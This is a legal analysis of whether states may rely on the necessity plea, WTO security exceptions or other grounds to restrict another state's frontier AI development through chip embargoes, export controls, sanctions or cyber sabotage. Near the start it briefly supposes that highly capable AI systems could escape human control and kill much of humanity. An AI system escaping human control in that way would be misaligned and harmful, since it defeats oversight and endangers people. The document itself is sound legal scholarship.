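# Necessity and the precautionary principle as legal grounds for restricting technology development

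## The legal background: obligations, excuses and precaution

A state might use two ideas in international law, necessity and the precautionary principle, to defend restricting a dangerous technology beyond its own borders. A state that has broken an obligation can plead necessity by arguing that the breach was the only way to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm, though states disagree about how far the principle binds them.

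Suppose a group of states fears a catastrophe from frontier AI development, meaning training or research intended to produce AI systems at least as capable as any that exist. Necessity and the precautionary principle both bear on whether those states (the denying states) may stop another state (the denied state) from pursuing such development, and on what legal ground, even though the denied state has broken no rule and threatens nobody in particular.

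Some prominent AI researchers think that systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill a large part of humanity, perhaps all of it. If they are right, the harm would spread beyond the state whose laboratory caused it, and a state would gain little by restricting only its own laboratories while others carried on. Restriction looks feasible. Training a frontier system takes huge numbers of specialised chips, companies in a handful of countries control the hardest steps in making them, and most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. A small group of states could probably cut off the supply of chips to the rest.

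Political demand for restriction has grown too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More calls for a halt or slowdown followed in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, has drafted an international agreement on the subject.

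Legal writing has only begun to address this question. In April 2026 the law professor Sergey Sayapin argued in *International Law for a Fragile World* that law which operates only after a breach comes too late when the harm is irreversible, and that some technologies need "collective constraint independent of unilateral consent". Sayapin is proposing that the law should change to provide shared oversight, which is very different from claiming that a few states may already keep AI from the others on their own authority. No court has ruled on such a claim, so any answer has to come from general rules that lawyers developed for other dangers.

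### Where obligations come from

A state needs an excuse only if it has broken an obligation. Treaties create obligations for the states that join them. Customary international law also binds states. Under the orthodox test, described in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (Sloane, 2012), a customary rule requires a consistent and widespread practice, often a long-standing one, that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Courts also use general principles of law, such as good faith, mostly to fill gaps.

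Primary rules set obligations. Secondary rules deal with what follows from a breach: which acts count as acts of the state, what might excuse them, and what the state must do to repair the damage. The main text on secondary rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007), a body of legal experts at the United Nations, finished in 2001 after nearly half a century of work and published with a commentary. Part One defines a wrongful act and lists the excuses, Part Two covers consequences such as reparation, Part Three covers who may complain and how, and Part Four contains general provisions. The Articles don't cover whether a state may ban the export of chips, which depends on trade treaties and other primary rules.

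A state can breach an obligation from any source, provided that the obligation binds that state. The Commission wrote of breaching an "obligation" rather than a "rule" because a rule may exist without applying to the state in question. A state that never joined a treaty breaches no obligation by ignoring it, unless custom imposes the same duty.

### What an excuse does

The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France illustrates how primary and secondary rules work. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)*, two French agents, Mafart and Prieur, sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour in 1985 to prevent protests against French nuclear tests. One person died, and a New Zealand court sentenced the agents to ten years in prison. In July 1986, after a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, the two governments agreed that the agents would instead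 live on Hao, a Pacific atoll with a French military base. The agents could not leave the atoll for any reason unless both governments consented.

France flew Mafart to Paris in December 1987 for medical treatment. In May 1988 it flew out Prieur, who was pregnant and whose father was dying. New Zealand had consented to neither flight. The 1990 award, available on Justia as *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)*, applied the law of treaties to determine what France had promised and the law of state responsibility to determine whether France's reasons excused the breach.

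The tribunal rejected France's plea of force majeure, which requires that compliance be materially impossible, not just difficult. It accepted distress, which excuses officials who act to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care, but only for Mafart's removal. By February 1988 the emergency had passed, and France should have sent him back. The tribunal found no excuse for Prieur's removal.

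Mafart's case illustrates how a circumstance precluding wrongfulness works. This is the Articles' name for a fact that stops a breach from counting as wrongful. The obligation survives, but the state is not responsible for failing to perform it while the circumstance lasts, and must perform it again once the circumstance ends. The International Law Commission wrote that these circumstances work as "a shield rather than a sword". The state that invokes one must prove that it applies. If denying states succeeded with such a plea, they would avoid responsibility for what they had done, but they would not acquire a right to keep the denied state out of AI permanently.

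The Articles list six such circumstances: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Against a harmless state, most of them drop out quickly:

- The denied state has not consented.
- It has made no armed attack, which self-defence under the UN Charter presupposes.
- Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful, non-forcible acts that a state takes against another to make it stop its own earlier breach, and here there is no earlier breach.
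- Nothing makes it materially impossible for the denying states to keep their obligations, so force majeure does not apply.
- Distress concerns particular people in an official's care, and the population of the world is not in anyone's care in that sense.

The remaining plea is necessity, which, as the Commission noted, does not depend on the injured state's prior conduct. This makes it the natural ground for restricting a harmless state, but also makes it dangerous.

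### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 contains the plea. In the text that the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces, it has two paragraphs, one with conditions and one with exclusions. Taken together, they mean that a state may not plead necessity unless all of the following are true:

1. The act protects an essential interest. By the Commission's reading this can be an interest of the state itself or of the international community as a whole.
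2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
3. The act is the only way to protect it.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state or states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
5. The obligation does not itself exclude the plea.
6. The acting state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

A state that fails any one of these conditions loses the plea. Under Article 26, none of the excuses on the list can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no departure is allowed, such as the ban on aggression. If denying states invaded a country to seize its data centres, they could not rely on Article 25, whatever they feared.

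Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril, and a state that cannot prove one may want to use the precautionary principle to argue that it should not have to.

### Why the wording is negative

Under the Commission's rule, necessity "may not be invoked" by a state unless certain conditions hold. The Commission explains in its commentary that it worded the rule negatively because the plea is exceptional and the drafters were worried about abuse. Their leading example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914.

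On 4 August 1914 the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law". The Spectator (1914) reprinted an English version of the speech from *The Times*. Bethmann-Hollweg admitted that the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg broke international law, called it a wrong, and promised that Germany would make it good once it had reached its military goal. He justified the invasion by saying that France stood ready to march through Belgium and could wait, while Germany could not. Belgium and Luxembourg had done nothing to Germany, and he described their protest as just.

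States that refused to sell chips would likewise be acting against harmless countries because of a danger that they had assessed themselves and that might well come from elsewhere. In other respects the comparison is unfair to them, because refusing to sell chips is very different from invading a country. The 1914 plea would also fail today under Article 26, without any need to consider the conditions of Article 25.

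*The Spectator* has the Chancellor speaking of "a state of necessity", but the German word was *Notwehr*, which the Commission translates as self-defence. He conflated the two ideas. They are separate grounds in the Articles, so a state that faces no armed attack cannot rely on self-defence, the more respectable of the two.

In 1990, the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal doubted whether general international law recognised a plea of necessity. It described the International Law Commission's draft of what later became Article 25 as one that "allegedly authorizes a State to take unlawful action", called the proposal controversial, and quoted a textbook for the view that no general principle allows a defence of necessity. The tribunal was more comfortable with distress, which protects human beings, than with a plea that protects the state as such. According to the text on Justia, the case was decided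 on distress, so the remarks about necessity did not determine the outcome. The Commission finished its work only eleven years later.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, removed most of that doubt in 1997 in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The Court accepted necessity as part of customary international law but rejected Hungary's attempt to use it. It also said that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, roughly the opposite of what Bethmann-Hollweg had assumed.

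### How secure the plea is

Sloane thinks the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as customary law too quickly. In 1997 the Court cited only the International Law Commission's draft as authority for calling the plea custom. In 2001 the Commission cited the Court in support of the finished article. In 2004 the Court applied the article again, still without examining what states had done.

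This complaint about method is fair, but the Commission also listed some state practice. Portugal seized British property in 1832 to feed troops fighting an insurrection. Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas in 1893 to save the seals from extermination. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn off the oil. Sloane argues that the older incidents support only a state's right to preserve its own existence, which is narrower than Article 25, and that the environmental ones often rest on little more than an official's use of the word "necessity". The *Torrey Canyon* case is weaker still, since by the Commission's account Britain offered no legal justification. Sloane also points out that, until the arbitrations over Argentina's financial crisis at the turn of the century, no tribunal had upheld the plea for anything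 except self-preservation.

If Sloane is right, denying states could no longer plead the interests of humanity at large. For AI, this might matter less than expected, because the catastrophe they fear would destroy them too, and the older doctrine covered threats to a state's existence. The larger difference is in how the doctrine treats the restricted state. The older doctrine put self-preservation before any injury to another state, whereas Article 25 also requires denying states to show that they are not seriously impairing an essential interest of the state they restrict. The modern text therefore protects the restricted state better than the tradition Sloane finds in the precedents.

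Newer evidence mostly favours the Court's view. *Plea of necessity*, a page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, collects the positions of eight states, published between 2019 and 2024, on using the plea against cyberattacks. Germany stated that the Articles reflect custom on this point. Norway's position, the most relevant to harmless states, is that a state under attack may, under certain conditions, disrupt a hostile operation that runs through infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. But seven of the eight states are European (the other is Japan), and disrupting an identified cyber operation is a much smaller step than denying a whole technology to a country in advance.

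The Articles are still not a treaty, and governments disagree about whether they should become one. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate in October and November 2025, records that several delegations favoured a convention, while others feared that negotiations would unravel the text. In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), the American delegate said that certain articles go beyond existing customary law, without saying which. The British delegate, in the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), described the Articles as a mixture of existing law and proposals for new law, and noted that states still disagree about how far they reflect customary law.

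The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the Articles on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will next consider the subject in 2028. A state that pleaded necessity over AI before then would have to rely on customary international law. It could cite the 1997 judgment to show that the plea exists, but it would have no precedent for applying it to AI.

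## Which restrictions break an obligation and need an excuse

Whether states need a plea of necessity to deny another state a technology depends on the method they use, because each method comes under different rules. They might refuse to sell chips, control what buyers later do with them, impose sanctions, interfere with computers in the other state, or use force.

### Refusing to sell chips

Customary international law contains no general duty to trade. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. Nicaragua had brought the case against the United States over its support for armed rebels, and also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and banned all trade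 with it in May 1985. The Court found that this pressure did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters that each state is free to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

A total embargo on a small, poor country is harsher than a refusal to sell it one kind of chip. Customary law therefore very probably allows states to withhold chips, even if they hope this will make the other state give up its AI programme. But the Court ruled only on the measures before it, so a state denied chips could still argue that losing all access to AI is worse than anything Nicaragua suffered, and amounts to coercion.

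The Court nevertheless found that the embargo broke the United States' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with Nicaragua. The treaty contained an exception for measures necessary to protect essential security interests. The Court judged for itself whether the embargo was necessary, and saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which the United States had been criticising for four years, had become a threat in May 1985.

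The most important treaties for chip restrictions are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which nearly every large economy belongs. Article XI of its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), prohibits bans and quotas on exports as well as imports, including those imposed through export licences. Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country to give it to like goods bound for every other member. States that sold advanced chips to each other but withheld them from another WTO member would appear to breach both articles. A state outside the WTO could not bring a complaint under either article.

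GATT has two sets of exceptions. States that fear a catastrophe could invoke the general ones in Article XX, which cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. But a WTO panel decides for itself whether a measure is necessary, and the member may not discriminate arbitrarily or use the exception to disguise protection of its own industry. States that denied exports to others while continuing frontier AI development at home would struggle to meet these conditions. China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earths in 2014 partly for a similar reason, because it had not put comparable limits on domestic users.

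### The security exception

Article XXI is more generous to the acting state. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint the text and the leading rulings in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

- it relates to fissionable materials;
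- it relates to traffic in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A separate paragraph covers action that a member takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so it would protect states that withheld chips on the Security Council's orders. Without such an order, states could invoke the military category if the buyer supplies an army. They could withhold chips from a civilian laboratory in a harmless country only in an emergency.

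*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), published in April of that year, was the first WTO panel report to interpret Article XXI. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, several countries imposed sanctions on Russia, and Russia banned imports of certain foods and raw materials from them. From January 2016 it also made road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan detour through Belarus, and that year it banned some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory at all. Ukraine complained that the detour and the ban broke the WTO's rules on transit.

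Russia did not try to show that it had followed those rules. It argued that under Article XXI the state invoking it could alone decide whether there was an emergency, what its security required and what measures to take. The United States, taking part as a third party, agreed that the panel could not rule on the matter. The panel rejected this. It accepted that the words "which it considers" could grammatically govern the whole provision, but thought that the three categories would limit nothing if each state could decide for itself whether its situation fell into one. The negotiating record supported the panel. In 1947 an American delegate had warned that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests would "permit anything under the sun".

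The panel then divided the test between itself and the acting state:

1. The panel decides whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations. It described such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political and economic quarrels do not count unless they give rise to military interests or interests in law and public order. Russia passed easily, since the UN General Assembly had recognised by 2016 that the situation with Ukraine involved armed conflict.
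2. The panel decides whether the state acted during the emergency, which is a question of dates.
3. The state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state has to explain them. Russia said very little, and the panel found even that "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so plain.
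4. The panel checks that the measure is not implausible as a way of protecting those interests.
5. The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

The fifth step makes Article XXI much easier to satisfy than Article 25, which requires proof that there was no other way. Weiler and colleagues' extracts show that the European Union asked the panel to consider whether Russia had reasonable alternatives and had taken account of third parties. The panel left it to Russia to decide whether its measures were necessary.

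According to *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023), all the later cases followed the panel's way of defining an emergency. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's complete break with Qatar was an emergency. It excused Saudi measures that prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not excuse the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes, because the failure had no plausible connection to Saudi security. A government can therefore fail the test in the fourth step, even though that test is weak.

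The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, and it defended them on security grounds. According to *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022), its stated concern was that worldwide overproduction was damaging American manufacturers. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint. The panels found no emergency in international relations. They required, among other things, that an emergency be at least comparable to war in its effect on those relations. Third World Network reports that the panels recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with its obligations.

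The other case concerned an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". According to the summary in *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, the United States failed to show that the situation in Hong Kong was an emergency. That panel thought an emergency meant something close to a breakdown in relations between states.

### Whether AI risk is an emergency in international relations

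No panel has considered whether a general fear of catastrophe from AI is an emergency of the right kind. On the reasoning so far, it probably is not.

Denying states would be protecting an essential security interest. The *Transit* panel said that such interests include protecting a state's territory and population from external threats, and an AI system that escaped from a foreign laboratory would be such a threat. But the required crisis between states is missing. The steel cases are the closest comparison, because overproduction was also a diffuse, worldwide problem that no single government had created. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than steel overproduction, but the panels measured an emergency by its effect on international relations, and a denying state may be on excellent terms with a peaceful country that is building its first large data centre.

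Timing is also a problem, because a member has to act during the emergency, whereas denying states want to act well before any catastrophe, while they can still prevent one. They would have to argue that the emergency has already begun. They could cite the panel's phrase "heightened tension or crisis" and say that governments are already in a dangerous race to build systems that nobody can control.

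That rivalry is probably their best argument, and it might even justify restrictions on harmless countries. The exception does not require the restricted state to be a party to the emergency. Russia's transit bans also kept Ukrainian goods from buyers in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which had no part in the conflict, and Russia still won the case. A denying state could say that its relations with a rival are in crisis and that chips sold to a third country will leak to the rival. It would have to show a plausible risk of a leak, and its case would rest on the rival rather than on the danger of AI itself. The argument would be weaker if the third country had good safeguards and wanted the chips for its own laboratory.

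A serious incident could change the answer. If an AI system caused deaths in several countries, or governments began to blame each other for attacks by escaped systems, "general instability" might be an accurate description.

Losing such a case would have limited consequences for a powerful state anyway. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. According to *Appeals After the Appellate Body*, members can still appeal, but their cases join a long backlog and go unheard. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings, so those reports have no binding force. It is also pressing other members to accept that a state invoking Article XXI is the sole judge of whether it applies. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, objects that this would give industrial policy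 immunity in a form that most developing countries cannot use. Under that reading, a state could also withhold chips from anyone by declaring a security interest, and would never need Article 25 to excuse a breach of trade law.

### Controlling re-export and remote access

A ban on direct sales does little if a buyer can resell the chips or rent out their computing power. The United States has been extending its controls to deal with this since October 2022, when it first restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

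The broadest attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system). It would have limited supply to many states that nobody regarded as a threat. Industry and allied governments protested, and the United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

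The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same restriction applies to Macau. Recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

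The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and much less than a frontier training run uses. Operators must combine the totals of data centres linked to work as one. The rule also covers data centres that take on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive, and American chips built into foreign products. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

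The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. These five countries are the nearest existing equivalent to the denied state. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the risk that chips will be diverted, and does not accuse the five countries of building anything dangerous. It adds that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status under American export controls.

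None of this is yet an example of a state denying AI to others for the safety of the world. The Bureau says it fears that adversaries will use AI for weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. A licence requirement is also weaker than a refusal, and American companies can still build data centres in all five countries. But a chip bound for Brazil now needs a licence that the same chip bound for many other WTO members does not, so the United States would have to defend the difference under GATT's Article XXI. Renting out computing power is a service, so remote access raises a parallel issue under the WTO's agreement on services. That agreement contains almost the same security exception, and members' duties under it vary with the commitments each has made.

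China challenged the earlier controls on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO dispute. According to USTR, the office that handles American trade negotiations, the complaint covers advanced chips, supercomputer items, chipmaking equipment and related services and technologies. Taiwan asked to join the talks, citing its industry's 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, USTR reserved the American position that WTO dispute settlement cannot deal with national security. China does not appear to have requested a panel, the next step, so nearly four years later there is no ruling on whether chip controls breach GATT.

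Controls on re-export also face an objection under customary law, which limits a state's power to regulate what foreigners do abroad and generally requires some real connection between the state and the conduct. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States controls certain chips made abroad with American technology. Kanth quotes China's complaint in November 2022 that these rules in effect "dictate" export controls to other WTO members and trespass on their sovereign rights. European governments made a similar complaint in 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States withdrew the measures within months.

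If China and the Europeans are right, the breach is partly against the country where the chips are. A state that tried to control a data centre in Malaysia to deny another state computing power could need an excuse for breaching its obligations to Malaysia as well as to the other state.

### Sanctions and foreign investors

Denying states might go further and freeze the assets of the denied state's AI companies, or cut them off from foreign banks. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) treats sanctions as retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. That is right for many sanctions, such as stopping aid or refusing visas, but others may break an obligation. Trade sanctions are subject to GATT, and freezing a central bank's reserves may breach the immunity that states owe each other's property, though lawyers disagree about this.

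Investment treaties are the other constraint. In them, a government typically promises foreign investors fair treatment and compensation if it takes their property, and the investors can usually sue it directly before an arbitral tribunal. These promises cover only investments inside the country that makes them. A laboratory that cannot buy chips from abroad would normally have no claim, but the owner of a data centre that the host government has shut down might. If Malaysia closed a Chinese-owned data centre to avoid losing its own supply of American chips, the owner's claim would be against Malaysia, even though the pressure came from the United States.

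Some investment treaties have their own security exceptions. If such an exception applies, the state has not broken the treaty, whereas necessity matters only after a tribunal has found a breach. A committee pointed this out in 2007 when it reviewed one of the arbitrations over Argentina's financial crisis, and it criticised the original tribunal for failing to distinguish the two.

Trade agreements differ in the same way. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a security exception without GATT's list of categories, so a party can rely on it without proving an emergency. States that expect to restrict AI could write similar clauses into future treaties, but adding them to existing treaties would require the consent of the other parties, including the states they want to restrict.

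### Acting inside the denied state

Breaking into a foreign laboratory's computers to delete a model or spoil its training puts a state in a much worse legal position than cutting off supply, which takes place mostly on the denying states' own territory.

How much worse depends on how a government thinks sovereignty applies to computers, and Kurosaki divides governments into three camps. France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule but look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions before finding a breach. Britain does not accept that international law yet contains a separate rule of sovereignty and relies on non-intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself.

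The first two camps would treat deleting a model or disabling the chips that run it as a breach. Secretly corrupting the training data is harder to classify. France and the African Union would object to the intrusion itself, but under the Western test the victim might have to wait months or years to show that its model no longer worked properly. Under the British approach the victim must show coercion, and Kurosaki argues that covert data poisoning does not take away a government's freedom to choose its policy. That argument is less convincing when the sabotage is meant to stop a national AI programme, because a government that has decided to build a model loses control over that decision if another state makes it impossible to carry out.

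States that deny technology to others would need an excuse for fewer operations if they took a narrow view of sovereignty, but they would also have less legal protection when someone broke into their own laboratories. Kurosaki mainly argues that Britain and the United States now regard their AI infrastructure as a strategic asset while holding legal positions that leave it exposed to quiet theft. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had national projects to build AI capabilities free of foreign control, so a growing number of governments have a reason to favour the stricter rule on sovereignty.

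Bombing or seizing a data centre would breach the UN Charter's ban on force, and Article 26 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rules out necessity as an excuse for aggression. The Commission adds in its commentary on Article 25 (paragraph 21) that necessity does not cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, so any justification has to come from those rules.

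### Where necessity still matters

A group of states that controlled the supply of chips could probably deny frontier AI to much of the world without pleading necessity. They could stop selling to any country with which they had no relevant treaty. If the country were a WTO member, they would first try Article XXI, under which they would judge for themselves what was necessary.

They would need to plead necessity under trade law if a panel found a breach and no emergency in international relations. This could easily happen, because Article 25 does not require a crisis between states. The danger may come from nature, an accident or a technology. A catastrophic risk from AI in a time of diplomatic calm would fall outside the emergency clause of Article XXI but could, in principle, come within Article 25.

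The law is unsettled on whether a state that fails the test in GATT's Article XXI can plead necessity instead. A treaty can rule out necessity by implication. The International Law Commission gives the example of obligations designed for abnormal situations of peril, where allowing the plea would defeat the purpose of the rule. A denied state could argue that Article XXI exhaustively defines the emergencies that justify a restriction under GATT, which leaves no room for a separate plea of necessity. The denying states would reply that GATT contains no such exclusion, and that its negotiators in 1947 were thinking about war and had no reason to address a danger of this kind. The Commission accepts that states have pleaded necessity against many kinds of treaty obligation. The denied state's argument seems a little stronger for dangers that resemble war, and weaker for an accident in a civilian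 laboratory.

Denying states that disabled computers inside the denied state would have no comparable first defence. The rules on sovereignty and non-intervention come from custom and have no written security exception, and a harmless state has done nothing to justify countermeasures. The denying states would have to rely on necessity from the start and prove every condition of Article 25.

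## Proving a grave and imminent danger

If denying states plead necessity because they fear that AI could kill most of humanity, they will have little trouble proving an essential interest or the gravity of the harm, but they will struggle to show that the harm is certain enough. The International Court of Justice set a high standard in 1997, when Hungary pleaded necessity over two dams that its own scientists were unsure about.

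### Essential interests and grave perils

The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that whether an interest is "essential" depends on all the circumstances and cannot be settled in advance. The Commission's 1980 draft covered only an essential interest "of the State". The final text of 2001 dropped those words, so a state can also plead an interest of the international community.

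In 1980 the Commission's examples of essential interests included a state's existence, its economic survival, the survival of part of its population and the ecology of its territory. A government trying to save its people from extinction would plainly qualify. It would do better to plead the survival of its own population than that of humanity, because it would not have to explain who authorised it to speak for everyone else. An interest in staying ahead in AI would be much harder to call essential, and the denied state would probably allege that this was the real motive.

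Human extinction would undoubtedly be a grave enough danger to support a plea of necessity, but some pleas based on lesser dangers have failed on this point. In the *Russian Indemnity* arbitration, the Ottoman Empire argued that its finances had been too weak for it to pay a debt to Russia on time. The tribunal accepted the principle but called it a "manifest exaggeration" to suggest that paying six million francs would have endangered the empire's existence. Tribunals can also disagree about the same events. One held in 2005 that Argentina's financial crisis, though severe, had not amounted to total economic and social collapse, while another decided in 2006 that it had threatened Argentina's essential interests.

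The requirements of proof and timing are harder to meet. According to the Commission, a state must establish the peril "objectively", and a peril "merely apprehended as possible" is not enough. The peril must also be imminent "in the sense of proximate". But the Commission also accepted that a peril by definition has not yet happened, and that informed experts will often disagree about whether one exists, especially where the environment or the safety of large structures is at stake. Some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea, provided that the peril is "clearly established" on the evidence "reasonably available at the time".

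A court would therefore judge denying states by what scientists knew when the states acted. The states would not lose merely because the danger later turned out to be imaginary. But the Commission gave no percentage, so one has to look at the 1997 judgment, from which it took much of this language, for a sense of how much proof is enough.

### Hungary's case against the dams

According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty in September 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest and share the costs and electricity equally. A canal on the Czechoslovak side would carry most of the river to a large power station at Gabčíkovo. A second dam at Nagymaros, more than 100 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the flow. The project would also help shipping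 and prevent floods, and the treaty required both countries to protect nature and water quality.

Work on the Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros dams began in 1978. Hungary asked to slow the work down in 1983, mostly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 agreed with Czechoslovakia to speed it up again. By that spring the Gabčíkovo dam was 85 per cent complete, while at Nagymaros the builders had put up only some dykes and a temporary barrier. On 13 May, after intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it also suspended work at Dunakiliti, where another dam was to create the reservoir for Gabčíkovo, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros.

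Hungary claimed a "state of ecological necessity". Its fears centred on a way of running the power station called peak mode, in which operators would hold the river back and release it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. Hungary alleged two sets of dangers:

- Around Gabčíkovo, the old riverbed would shrink to a trickle and groundwater would fall across most of the Szigetköz, a Hungarian plain threaded with side channels of the river. Water in the 60-square-kilometre reservoir would stagnate, and the river's plants and animals would die out.
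- At Nagymaros, silt would build up above the dam and the riverbed would erode below it. The erosion would damage the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's drinking water.

Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, did not deny that there could be ecological problems, but it argued that Hungary was far too pessimistic, that engineers could fix most of the problems, and that the two governments had never agreed how far to use peak mode.

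Some of the most damaging evidence came from Hungary's own experts. In June 1989 the Hungarian deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart that a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had concluded that "we do not have adequate knowledge of the consequences of environmental risks". The committee considered the risk unacceptable but said that nobody could say for certain that the harm would follow. In its report, it asked for at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed, because no forecast would be trustworthy without it.

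### Why Hungary lost

The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. On the peril, it reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A peril is a risk of damage, so a state can plead necessity before any damage has happened.
2. Uncertainty, however serious, cannot on its own establish that a peril exists. The state must prove a real peril at the time when it acts.
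3. "Imminent" means immediate or near, which goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'".
4. A peril that lies far in the future may still count as imminent, if the state shows at the time that the distance does not make it "any less certain and inevitable".

Both governments had filed extensive scientific material, but the Court declined to decide whose science was better because it thought Hungary's argument failed either way. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros were long-term and uncertain, partly because nobody had yet settled the rules for operating the power station. The threat to Budapest's water looked more pressing, but digging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there before 1980, and much of the harm therefore predated the project. The damage around Gabčíkovo would come from slow natural processes whose effects were difficult to assess. The Court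 found nothing in the Academy's report to suggest that its scientists knew of a definite peril.

The Court held, by fourteen votes to one, that Hungary had not been entitled to stop work. It added that Hungary had other ways to protect itself and had helped bring about the situation. It did not need to consider how badly Hungary had harmed Czechoslovakia's interests.

For AI, the most important passage concerns Gabčíkovo. The Court wrote that, however "grave" the peril might have been, it was difficult to see it as "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'". The Court thus inferred imminence from certainty. A state can apparently prove imminence by showing either that the harm is close or that it is bound to happen. A danger that is both distant and uncertain does not qualify, whatever its size. A denying state that is worried about systems nobody has built yet cannot say that a catastrophe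 is inevitable, so it would have to argue that one is near.

### Judge Herczegh's dissent

Géza Herczegh, who was Hungarian, was the only judge to vote for Hungary on this point. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh* defines a grave peril as a "strong likelihood" of harmful effects and very extensive damage, and argues that the threat to Budapest met even the Court's strict test.

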